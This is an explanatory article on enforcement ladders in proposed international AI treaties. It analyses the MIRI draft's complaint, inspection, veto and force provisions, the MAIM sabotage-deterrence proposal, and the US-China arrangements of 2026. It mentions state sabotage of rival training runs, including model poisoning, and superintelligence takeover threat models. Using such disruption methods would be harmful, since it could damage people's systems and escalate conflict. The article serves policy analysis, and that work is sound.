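# Enforcement ladders in international AI agreements: the order of sanctions and exceptions for bad faith

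## What is an enforcement ladder, and why would an AI agreement need one?

An enforcement ladder is an agreed sequence of responses to a suspected treaty violation, ordered from mild to severe. An early step is for one government to ask another a question. Later steps include inspections, a ruling by arbitrators or judges, and penalties such as trade restrictions. Some proposals for AI make military force the last step. Treaties on weapons and trade have used sequences like this for decades. People who draft limits on advanced AI have to decide which steps to include, in what order, and whether a government may ever skip some of them.

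### One suspicious building

Suppose two states, Arland and Borland, have signed an agreement limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. (Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. For the largest models, it uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.) Analysts in Arland notice from satellite images that an industrial site in Borland gives off far more heat than it did last year. Borland's public records list the site as an aluminium smelter, but an informant tells the analysts that the building is full of AI chips and that a forbidden training run began there three weeks ago.

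Arland could:

- ask Borland what the building is for;
- request a challenge inspection, meaning a visit by inspectors at short notice;
- take the dispute to arbitrators, or to a council that the treaty set up;
- stop selling chips to Borland, freeze its assets or suspend its rights under the treaty;
- sabotage the site's computers or power supply;
- bomb the data centre.

The most detailed draft treaty, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 (the MIRI draft), provides for the last two entries.

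Suppose Arland bombs first and the building really is a smelter. Arland has killed people and perhaps started a war, and every other signatory has learned that keeping to the limit won't protect it from attack. Suppose instead that the informant was right and Arland takes every step in turn. Borland answers the question after two weeks, haggles over the inspectors' visas for a month and names its arbitrator on the last permitted day. By the time of the hearing, the model is finished. Arland can't easily reverse that, because the model is a set of files that Borland can copy and hide.

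The order of the steps also affects what Arland can learn. If it bombs a site before inspecting it, inspectors will find only rubble. But if it starts with a polite question, a guilty Borland is warned and can move the chips before anyone visits. Some steps are also much easier to reverse than others. A government that turns out to be wrong can lift a sanction and apologise, but it can't undo a bombing.

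### The vocabulary

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The continuous collection of information about what parties do | Arland photographs Borland's large industrial sites every day |
| Verification | Judging from monitoring, inspections and intelligence whether a party is complying | Inspectors compare the machines in the building with Borland's records and conclude that it broke the limit |
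| Arbitration | A binding decision by arbitrators whom the disputing states help to choose | Each state names one arbitrator, those two pick a third, and the panel rules |
| Adjudication | A decision on a dispute by a standing body, such as a court or a treaty council | The treaty's council votes that Borland is in breach |
| Countermeasure | An otherwise unlawful but non-forcible act that a wronged state may take to make another state comply | Arland stops honouring an aviation treaty with Borland until the inspectors get in |
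| Sanction | A penalty short of force | Arland freezes the assets of the company that runs the site |
| Coercive measure | Any step that imposes costs on a state against its will, from sanctions to military force | The asset freeze counts, and so does an air strike |

Monitoring is collecting evidence, and it is easily confused with verification, which is deciding whether that evidence shows compliance. Many disputes arise in moving from the first to the second. For example, Arland and Borland may agree that a photograph is genuine and still disagree about what it proves.

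The same act can also be both a sanction and a countermeasure. Calling it a sanction describes it as a penalty, while calling it a countermeasure makes the legal claim that an earlier wrong excuses an act that would otherwise break the law. Arland would need that excuse to stop selling chips to Borland if it had promised in a trade treaty to sell them, but not otherwise.

### Why governments do the enforcing

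States have no equivalent of the courts, backed by police, that can hold a company to a contract. The International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its authority to do so, and it has no force of its own to carry out its judgments. The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every member state, and it can authorise war, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members, and neither would let the Council sanction it.

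If the parties want a limit on AI to hold, they have to enforce it themselves by withholding trade, paying for inspectors and making threats. An enforcement ladder is their advance agreement on how they will do this. It serves partly to warn a state that is thinking of cheating and partly to restrain its accusers, who agree not to start with an air strike.

How hard it is to verify compliance depends a good deal on what the agreement limits. A treaty could set a single figure for training compute, the number of calculations that go into making a model. Inspectors can't measure this from outside a building, so they would need the operator's records or a device attached to the chips. Limits on the chips themselves are easier to verify, because chips are physical goods that inspectors can count and the most advanced ones come from very few factories. A ban on certain research would cover work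 that needs much less hardware and leaves its evidence in notebooks and emails. Governments might instead forbid particular capabilities, such as the ability to guide someone through making a pathogen. Such a ban targets the danger most directly, but someone has to test a model to find out what it can do, and by then the prohibited model already exists.

### Two promises

Credibility here means how far the parties believe each other's promises to punish violations and not to punish compliance. The second promise gets less attention than it deserves. A threat gives a party a reason to comply only if complying removes the threat. If Borland expects Arland to cut off its chips whether or not it complies, it loses nothing by cheating.

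The United States already restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, so a future treaty that threatened China with the loss of American chips would do little to deter violations unless the United States first agreed to sell China more of them in return for compliance. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, which also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington has its own security reasons for the restrictions, but they apply even though China has not broken any AI agreement.

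The two promises also place conflicting demands on a ladder's design. Quick, severe steps make the first promise easier to believe, while slow steps that require plenty of evidence make the second easier to believe.

### Acting fast and being right

Breakout time is the time a violator needs, once it starts, to reach the result that the agreement forbids. The phrase comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually refers to the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. For a ladder to stop a violation, as opposed to punishing it afterwards, a simple inequality has to hold:

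time to detect + time for the steps + time for the penalty to bite < breakout time

In an invented timeline, Borland's training run takes 90 days, and the informant reports it on day 21. Borland then takes 14 days to answer the question, the inspection takes 30 and the arbitrators take 60. The ruling arrives on day 125, which is 35 days after the model was finished, and no sanction has had any effect by then.

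Skipping to the severe steps is risky because early evidence is often wrong, and more often than people tend to expect. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 odd-looking industrial sites hide a forbidden training run. Arland's monitoring flags 19 of those 20, but it also flags 5% of the 980 innocent sites, or 49. Only 19 of the 68 flagged sites, or 28%, are guilty, so a government that bombed on the strength of a flag would hit an innocent site about seven times in ten. If inspectors first visit all 68, find proof at 17 of the guilty sites and wrongly accuse one innocent site, then 17 of the 18 sites still under suspicion are guilty. The inspections take a month, and the improvement depends on the inspectors not repeating the satellite analysts' mistakes, which is a significant assumption.

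A dishonest government can exploit the delay. Bad faith is dishonest conduct under a treaty, such as pretending to comply or using the treaty's procedures only to gain time. Some drafters would add a bad-faith exception, which lets a party skip or shorten steps when the other side is alleged to be acting in bad faith. Arland would then not have to wait through 104 days of procedure while Borland trains its model. But if Arland alone decides when Borland is acting in bad faith, the steps protect Borland only as long as Arland chooses to follow them.

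### What exists in December 2026

No binding agreement between the leading AI powers contains an enforcement ladder. The existing arrangements are a handful of understandings and voluntary pledges, most only weeks or months old.

The most prominent is an understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both presidents agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, The Straits Times reported. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a looser account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

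Neither government has publicly explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be …*, and they have not settled which operations count as major. Compliance would be hard to check even with a precise text, because an outsider watching a missile launch can't see whether a person or a program approved it. The understanding also doesn't restrict anyone from building more capable models. More detail may follow, since The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in early December that the presidents would meet again within days, for the fourth time this year.

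Washington and Beijing have also started on what would be the lowest step of a ladder, a way to ask questions. Their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but a day later both governments announced that they would establish a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In mid-November, VOA (2026) reported that the notification mechanism was not yet operational and that the two governments still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials. Bloomberg's account of the Shenzhen meeting, carried in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, refers to a dialogue in which the two sides can notify each other of threats, but does not mention a working line.

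Such a channel could matter a great deal on the first day of a crisis. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who worries about AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. LaRoche argues that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The same article quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. None of these reports mentions a duty to answer or a penalty for silence.

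The White House has a separate arrangement with American companies. In September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models, a team inside the company that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

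The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of Elon Musk's xAI. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that each company is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. On the board review, the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by the end of January (CNA, 2026).

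A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that vets foreign investment, tested the accord against the legal standard for the committee's own deals, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, points out that in the accord's central sentence the signers "believe" that each company "should" install the controls, which creates no obligation that a company could breach. The auditors may produce useful monitoring if they get real access. But a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty beyond embarrassment, and the accord binds no government.

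The Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, includes governments as well as companies. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies; the Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits Sakana AI. The developers promise mechanisms to shut down their models, even during training, and support for independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

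The text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French presidency's communiqué specified no sanctions regime, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed. The missing limits may be the bigger gap. Without agreed limits, no one can show that a signer has exceeded them, so nothing would trigger an enforcement ladder. The signers commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but leave open whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it would cover. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out.

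In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported a much wider idea, an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such a body could verify compliance, which no current arrangement between governments provides for. But his support doesn't oblige any state to negotiate, and negotiators would still have to decide what should happen if the body reported a violation. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. For now, anyone who wants to know how an enforcement ladder for AI would work has to study the drafts and the older treaties that governments have already had to enforce.

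## What order of steps does the most detailed draft treaty set?

The MIRI draft starts with a written complaint, followed by an explanation, an inspection, a ruling, sanctions and finally military force. A party that sees an emergency may go straight to force. If the accused is the United States or China, it can veto the inspection and the ruling, so in the disputes that matter most, the middle steps work only if it cooperates.

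*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the draft treaty as an appendix, with notes on each article. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would probably end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. Their agreement would halt work towards it until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They offer the draft as an illustration for diplomats to rework and call many of its numbers guesses. The version in the IASEAI'26 conference proceedings contains only the main argument and refers readers to the longer paper for the articles.

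### What Borland would have to hide

The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone who owns more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a declared and monitored building.

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make cheating too slow to be practical. An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and a training run might get half of that in practice. At that rate, 10^24 operations would take four years on 16 chips, compared with 56 hours on 10,000.

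Suppose the building in Borland recorded as an aluminium smelter holds 10,000 H100s. A 90-day run there would reach about 4 × 10^25 operations, almost forty times the limit. Having 10,000 chips in an undeclared building already violates the agreement, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out what the chips were computing.

### From the complaint to the ruling

Under Article XI, Arland first writes to Borland and sends copies to the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body. The Council runs the agreement and at first consists of only the United States and China, while the Technical Body is the agreement's technical staff. Borland must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The drafters borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but halved its ten-day limit for an explanation because AI moves quickly. They suspect that even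 five days may be too long.

If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, Arland can ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council can share what it knows, have the technical staff compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and order a challenge inspection.

Article X governs the inspection. Borland must open the building within 24 hours of the Council's call. In the meantime, officials from another party may search people and vehicles that leave, which makes it hard to drive 10,000 chips out. Arland and Borland must both approve the inspectors, but the technical staff keep lists of approved inspectors in advance, so Borland should have less chance to stall by arguing over names that day.

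The Council can order at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one party's territory, unless its members agree to change the number. This cap stops a hostile government from using inspections as harassment, and it also means that satellite images alone can't justify a visit. In the earlier example, Arland's monitoring flagged 68 industrial sites, and at 20 a year inspectors would need more than three years to inspect them all.

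Once the Council finds a violation, it may:

- require more monitoring or tighter restrictions on AI activities;
- require the violator to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend Protective Actions, the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or military action to stop prohibited AI development.

The list runs roughly from mild to severe, but the Council does not have to start with the mildest step. It can only "call for" sanctions and "recommend" force, so individual governments would have to carry them out.

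The quickest penalty is elsewhere in the draft, in Article VII, which requires the operator of a declared facility to switch off its chips whenever the technical staff judge that they can't verify what the chips are doing, even if nobody has proved a violation. The article also allows for on-chip mechanisms that would let the Council disable the chips remotely. This largely solves the problem of delay for declared data centres, because the operator loses computing time for as long as the doubt lasts, but it doesn't cover a building that Borland has never declared.

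### One data centre, date by date

In the timeline below, Borland's run begins on 1 March 2027, and Arland complains on 21 March, as soon as its informant comes forward.

| Date | Event | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The forbidden run begins | |
| 21 March, 09:00 | Arland complains to Borland | |
| 22 March, 21:00 | Last moment for Borland to acknowledge the complaint | 36 hours |
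| 26 March, 09:00 | Last moment for Borland to explain the building | 5 days |
| Unknown | The Council takes up the dispute | None |
| Unknown | The Council orders an inspection | None |
| One day after the order | Borland opens the building | 24 hours |
| Unknown | The inspectors finish and report | None |
| Unknown | The Council rules on whether Borland violated the agreement | None |
| Unknown | Sanctions begin, or Borland gives up the chips | None |
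| 29 May | The run ends and the model is finished | |

If the Council ordered the inspection on the morning of 26 March, inspectors would be inside by the next morning, with 63 days of the run left. That is very fast for arms control. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council, which could debate the inspection until June without breaking any rule.

Scher and colleagues write that they chose an aggressive timeline, measured in hours and days, in the hope that parties would wait for rulings before taking Protective Actions. But those deadlines apply only to Borland's answers and to opening the building. The ruling Arland would be waiting for has no deadline, which is awkward for the drafters' reasoning.

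Under the draft, the head of the technical staff can change the training limits immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change can stand for up to 30 days without the Council's approval. No one has a similar power to order an inspection.

Arland can save a few days by skipping the letter, because Article X lets any party with credible information request an inspection without first complaining under Article XI. If the Council agreed at once, inspectors could arrive on 22 March, and Borland would have one day's warning instead of six. The warning would be that short only if Borland isn't on the Council, since a member would learn of the request when it came to vote.

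The draft also sets no penalty for missing a deadline. If Borland ignores the complaint, Arland may go to the Council, as it could after an unsatisfactory answer, so the only added consequence for Borland is some suspicion.

### When a party may use force

Article XII is based on the premise that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Many international lawyers dispute this reading of Article 51.

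A party may take Protective Actions when it has "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence, or imminently intends to, in violation of the rules on training, chips or research. The target can be a member of the agreement or an outsider, and the action must be necessary and proportionate.

Article II presumes that any unauthorised AI development over the training limits aims at superintelligence, so Arland doesn't have to show what Borland was trying to build. This avoids arguments about intent that no inspector could settle, but it also sets a low bar for force. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both were ordinary commercial models in 2025. Under the agreement, an unapproved run of that size would count as an attempt to build something that could destroy humanity, and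 only the requirement that a response be "necessary" and "proportionate" would protect the operator from an air strike.

Refusing an inspection is not itself a ground for force, because only violations of Article I and Articles IV to VIII can justify Protective Actions, and the inspection rules are in Article X. The draft leaves Arland to decide whether a refusal is evidence that Borland is hiding chips, and Arland would probably decide that it is.

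Milder measures normally come first. Article XII mentions trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, and it describes force as a last resort. But it doesn't put the four measures in order or say how long a party must try them, and it doesn't require the steps in Article XI first. Arland could impose sanctions on Monday and bomb Borland on Friday without having asked it a question, requested an inspection or waited for a ruling, although Arland would then struggle to argue that it had no other choice. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which parties use force only in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives.

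The draft contains two ladders. One goes from complaint to inspection to ruling, and the other from evidence to sanctions to force. Article I commits the parties to the dispute process in order to minimise unnecessary Protective Actions, but no article requires a ruling before the use of force.

The requirement to try milder measures also exempts "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Article II defines 20 terms, including the unit for measuring chips, but not "emergency", "time-sensitive" or "credible evidence". An undeclared site with 10,000 H100s passes the training limit in 56 hours, so almost any violation large enough to worry about is time-sensitive. The exemption therefore covers the case that the agreement exists to prevent. Drafters might be able to narrow it, but under the current text Arland decides whether it applies.

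Once a party uses force, it takes on several duties:

- It publishes a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, either at the start or "as soon as security permits".
- It minimises harm to civilians and essential services where practicable, subject to the needs of the mission.
- It doesn't use the action as a pretext to take territory or resources, change a regime or pursue broader military aims.
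- It stops when the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the hardware, or when it decides for itself that the threat has passed.

The other parties, including the target if it is a party, promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. Afterwards the Council reviews the action. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond with the same measures it uses against other violators.

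The ban on reprisals would be hard to keep after a mistaken attack, which is when it matters most. Suppose Arland bombs the building, killing workers, and it really was a smelter. Arland could argue that its satellite images and informant were credible evidence, so Borland must not retaliate. Borland, which has no right to compensation under Articles XI or XII, would presumably answer that bombing a smelter can't have been necessary. Only the Council could settle the argument, and its review has no deadline either.

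### Why the drafters put force in writing

Many arms control treaties leave the threat of force unstated, and Scher and colleagues accept that an AI agreement could do the same. They give two reasons for stating it. They regard deterrence as central to the agreement, and a government is easier to deter if it knows exactly what will happen. Writing the threat down also lets them attach conditions to it, such as the public statement and the review.

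The drafters want force to be available because some governments may think that racing to superintelligence would benefit them. The enforcement ladder is meant for those governments, since a state that shared the drafters' fears would expect a superintelligence it built to kill its own people and would have no reason to cheat.

The paper also concedes that no agreement can stop a party from doing what it thinks necessary for its own security. This is surely true of the United States and China. If either became convinced that the other was weeks away from an uncontrollable superintelligence, it would not wait for a treaty council's approval.

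A treaty can't prevent a strike, but it does affect the consequences for the country that carries it out. If the agreement had no clause on force, Arland could still bomb the building, but it would then have to justify the attack to governments that had never promised to tolerate it. Article XII gives Arland a clause to cite and calls on everyone else not to retaliate. That makes the threat against a real violator more credible, but it also lowers the risk to Arland of carrying out a mistaken or dishonest strike. Whether the added credibility justifies that danger depends on how well the review works.

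### The accused has a vote

Article III requires consensus for all of the Council's "proactive" decisions, and Article X repeats the rule for challenge inspections. Because the Council's only two members are the United States and China, either can veto these decisions.

If Borland is a third country, the procedure may work reasonably well, because both superpowers would want to know about a secret data centre there. It could still fail if Borland is a close ally of one of them.

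If Borland is itself a Council member, it can simply vote against inspecting its own building. (The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled their inspections, has the opposite default: an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.)

The rule for finding a violation is less clear, because Article XI has no voting rule of its own and the draft doesn't define "proactive". A lawyer might argue that a ruling on a complaint is reactive and needs only a majority. But a majority of a two-member Council is both members, so the accused could still veto the ruling unless it had to sit out the vote, which the draft doesn't require. MIRI describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" that acts by unanimous consensus, but in a dispute between the United States and China, its only members would be the two disputants.

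Besides vetoing inspections and rulings, each Council member can overrule the technical staff's decisions, including one to switch off chips that no one can verify. When the Council reviews a Protective Action by one of its own members, that member can block a finding of misuse. The review is therefore weakest against the two countries most able to carry out a strike.

In a dispute between the two superpowers, few steps of the ladder remain. Arland complains, Borland answers within five days, Borland blocks the inspection, and Arland decides whether its own intelligence amounts to credible evidence. After that, Arland's own sanctions are the only peaceful step in the draft that Borland can't veto. Borland would also veto an appeal to the UN Security Council.

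Scher and colleagues designed the Council this way because, they argue, no AI agreement is viable without both countries, and neither would rely on anyone else to judge whether the other was cheating. The draft therefore has each country run its own verification using its own intelligence services. The technical staff must give both countries everything they receive, unfiltered, and the parties promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide activities from them. The drafters cite the Cold War missile treaties, under which Washington and Moscow also checked on each other directly.

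That is a fair defence of the monitoring, because Arland would know a lot about Borland even without the Council's help. It is a weaker defence of the enforcement, because even with good intelligence, Arland would have no option between sending a letter and launching a strike.

### The fifteen-member Council

Two months earlier, in September 2025, the draft had a Council that could outvote the accused. That version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book whose argument it was meant to put into practice. According to the notes, its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

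Its steps and deadlines are almost the same as in November. The September notes on *Article XI Dispute Resolution* already justify the five-day limit by comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The difference is in who decides:

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room to add others |
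| Vote to approve an inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Vote to find a violation | Majority | Consensus, on the most natural reading |
| Inspectors | Officials of a new international agency | A team that both sides approve |
| Review of Protective Actions | By the Council, which reports to a conference of all parties | By the Council alone |
| Deadline for a ruling | None | None |

Under *Article III* of the September draft, an accused superpower could have been outvoted. Under *Article X*, the agency would then have sent its own officials to the site, though the accused still had to approve the team. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), an August talk, described an earlier draft that was even more international in spirit. In that draft, a suspicious country could request an inspection from a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy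 Agency. The earlier draft also set the limit for unmonitored chips at eight H100s.

The redesign between the September and November drafts barely changed Article XII. The evidence test, the exemption for emergencies and the ban on reprisals are the same. The review clause is nearly identical too, which is probably the most serious flaw in the November text, because the clause now leaves the review to two governments, one of which may have carried out the attack. Under the September draft, if a superpower bombed the wrong building, fourteen other governments would review the attack, and a report would then go to every party.

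The September version also required the Council to seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote, but only on changes to technical limits. The same rule could have supplied the missing deadline for inspections and rulings, but the November version dropped it.

The September version was not necessarily better. A Council that can rule against a superpower is useful only if superpowers join, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting ten elected states vote to send inspectors into its data centres. The November version is easier to sign, though it is harder to enforce against the countries that matter most.

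### Why a state that leaves stays exposed

Borland might try to escape the ladder by leaving the agreement. Article XV allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a standard formula in arms control. The party must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must help ensure that it can't build dangerous AI afterwards. It hands over or destroys its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under supervision. The September *Article XV* has the same terms.

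A country that leaves the treaty can still face force. Article XII applies to non-parties, and under Article XV a former party remains subject to Protective Actions if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence. Otherwise Borland could serve out its notice, leave and start a training run that no one had a right to stop. The draft also reflects a concern that one withdrawal would set off a race among the remaining members.

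Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty but still came under UN sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test. They acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme. The precedent therefore shows that other states may punish a country that has left a treaty, but it gives little reason to think the punishment will work.

The promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions binds only parties, so it would not bind Borland after it left. A strike on Borland would then carry a greater risk of war than a strike on a member, at least to the extent that the agreement influences behavior. Their notes don't address this.

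The withdrawal terms have drawn some of the sharpest criticism in online discussion of the draft. One reader called them "undercooked" and asked what superpower would give up power that it could never take back. A drafter replied that the terms were outside the drafting team's expertise and expressed little confidence in them. The drafter also argued that leaving would be unattractive anyway, because member countries could keep running existing AI models on their chips, while outsiders would either get no chips or risk having their AI projects disrupted.

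That argument is convincing for a small country that has to import its chips. It is weaker for the United States, home to the company that designs most of them, and for China, which has a growing chip industry. Their incentive to stay would have to come mainly from fear of superintelligence or of each other.

Another critic doubts that anyone would carry out the threats, because governments tend to announce the strongest possible commitment and then back down when enforcing it would hurt them. Enforcing this agreement could mean bombing a nuclear power. Supporters answer that leaders would behave differently if they believed human extinction was at stake, and the draft relies on the same assumption. That assumption may be right, but no one can test it before the first violation.

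Scher and colleagues list some stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could build switches into each other's large chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. They could make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Or they could put the most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. The mutual switches would give each side a penalty much faster than sanctions and much less dangerous than an air strike. But they would also let either government disable the other's data centres on a false alarm, before any inspection or ruling.

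## How do other AI proposals order their enforcement?

The MIRI draft's enforcement ladder has gaps, but few other proposals spell out as much of one. Under the best-known alternative, each state watches its rivals and sabotages any project that alarms it, without a complaint procedure or council. Other proposals rely on safety institutes, blacklists or closed markets. These tend to be vague about what happens when a powerful government refuses to comply, even when they detail what a company must do. One proposal would have AI agents refuse instructions that break a treaty.

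### Sabotage without a court

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, predicts that governments will deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state with sole control could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even disarm a nuclear power. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it never would, so they would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. A government that expected sabotage would hold back.

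The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after a first strike. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to wreck a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

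Under MAIM, Arland would spy on the smelter instead of writing to Borland about it or waiting for a ruling. If Arland didn't like what it found, it could secretly tamper with the training run, then openly attack the site's computers, and finally bomb the site. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that physical attack is the last resort in the original proposal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, describes a similar ladder that includes model poisoning (corrupting a model while it learns) and, at the severe end, destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

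Sabotage gives Arland an option between a letter and a strike, where the MIRI draft offered little once Borland used its veto. Repeatedly crashing a training run would delay Borland by weeks and kill nobody. But Arland decides everything alone, including whether to start with the mildest step. MAIM in its minimal form needs no treaty, so no rule prohibits a state from skipping steps. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to announce their ladders and discuss thresholds in advance, and they think the more stable versions of MAIM would include agreed verification.

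### What would set it off?

A threat deters only if the other side has some idea what would trigger it, and several critics argue that MAIM has no clear threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it has at least one, which they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and each generation builds the next. They chose it because a country with a small lead could use it to leave everyone else behind. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that any state could get so far ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could be enough once machines do the research.

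The definition sets the threshold at full autonomy, which is hard to observe. AI already helps with research at the companies that build it, and from a satellite, a data centre where agents assist human researchers looks the same as one where agents have replaced them. Arland would need a source inside the company, and its analysts might still disagree about how much the remaining humans were doing.

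David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, objects that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years, and that if it were faster, states could agree on earlier thresholds with wider safety margins. They disagree about breakout time, which affects where enforcement can start. With six months, Arland can try covert sabotage and see whether Borland stops before going further, but if it had only ten days, it would have to begin with the severe steps or do nothing.

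Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that thresholds don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use words like "reasonable", and people manage to obey them. But Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague to guide anyone.

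The power grid seems a poor comparison for cases such as AI research, because no company comes close to shutting down a foreign grid in ordinary business, while AI companies work near the recursion line every day. If that line is vague, a firm that wants to comply has to guess how much automation is allowed, which weakens the promise that compliance will go unpunished.

### An attack that looks like a bug

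Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues warn that a state might attack too early because it misjudged a rival's progress. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* raises the related objection that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone), and that the resulting uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely.

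Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not their proposal. They argue that rivals would be tempted to strike with or without it, and that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models. An announced ladder would at least give rivals steps to take before attacking.

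That is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that the alternative is calm, but it depends on the early steps working as warnings, and covert sabotage is a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja write that when other communication fails, a rival can learn from an early escalation that it has crossed a line. They also write that MAIM can deter even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. It is hard to see how an unattributed attack could also give that warning. If Borland's run crashes and its engineers blame a faulty network cable, Borland has received no warning. If they find malware and can't trace it, Borland knows that someone objects, but not who or to what, and may well blame the wrong country.

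An open attack is a clearer signal than a covert one, but Borland's leaders would find it harder to ignore in front of their own public. A phone call would be clearer still, and the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to establish in September might carry one. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, the law professor Jae-min Lee suggests that emergency safeguards may be the most that countries can agree on while broader rules take years. Arland could use such a line to explain an open cyberattack or to ask about the smelter, but it would be unlikely to use it to admit to a covert attack.

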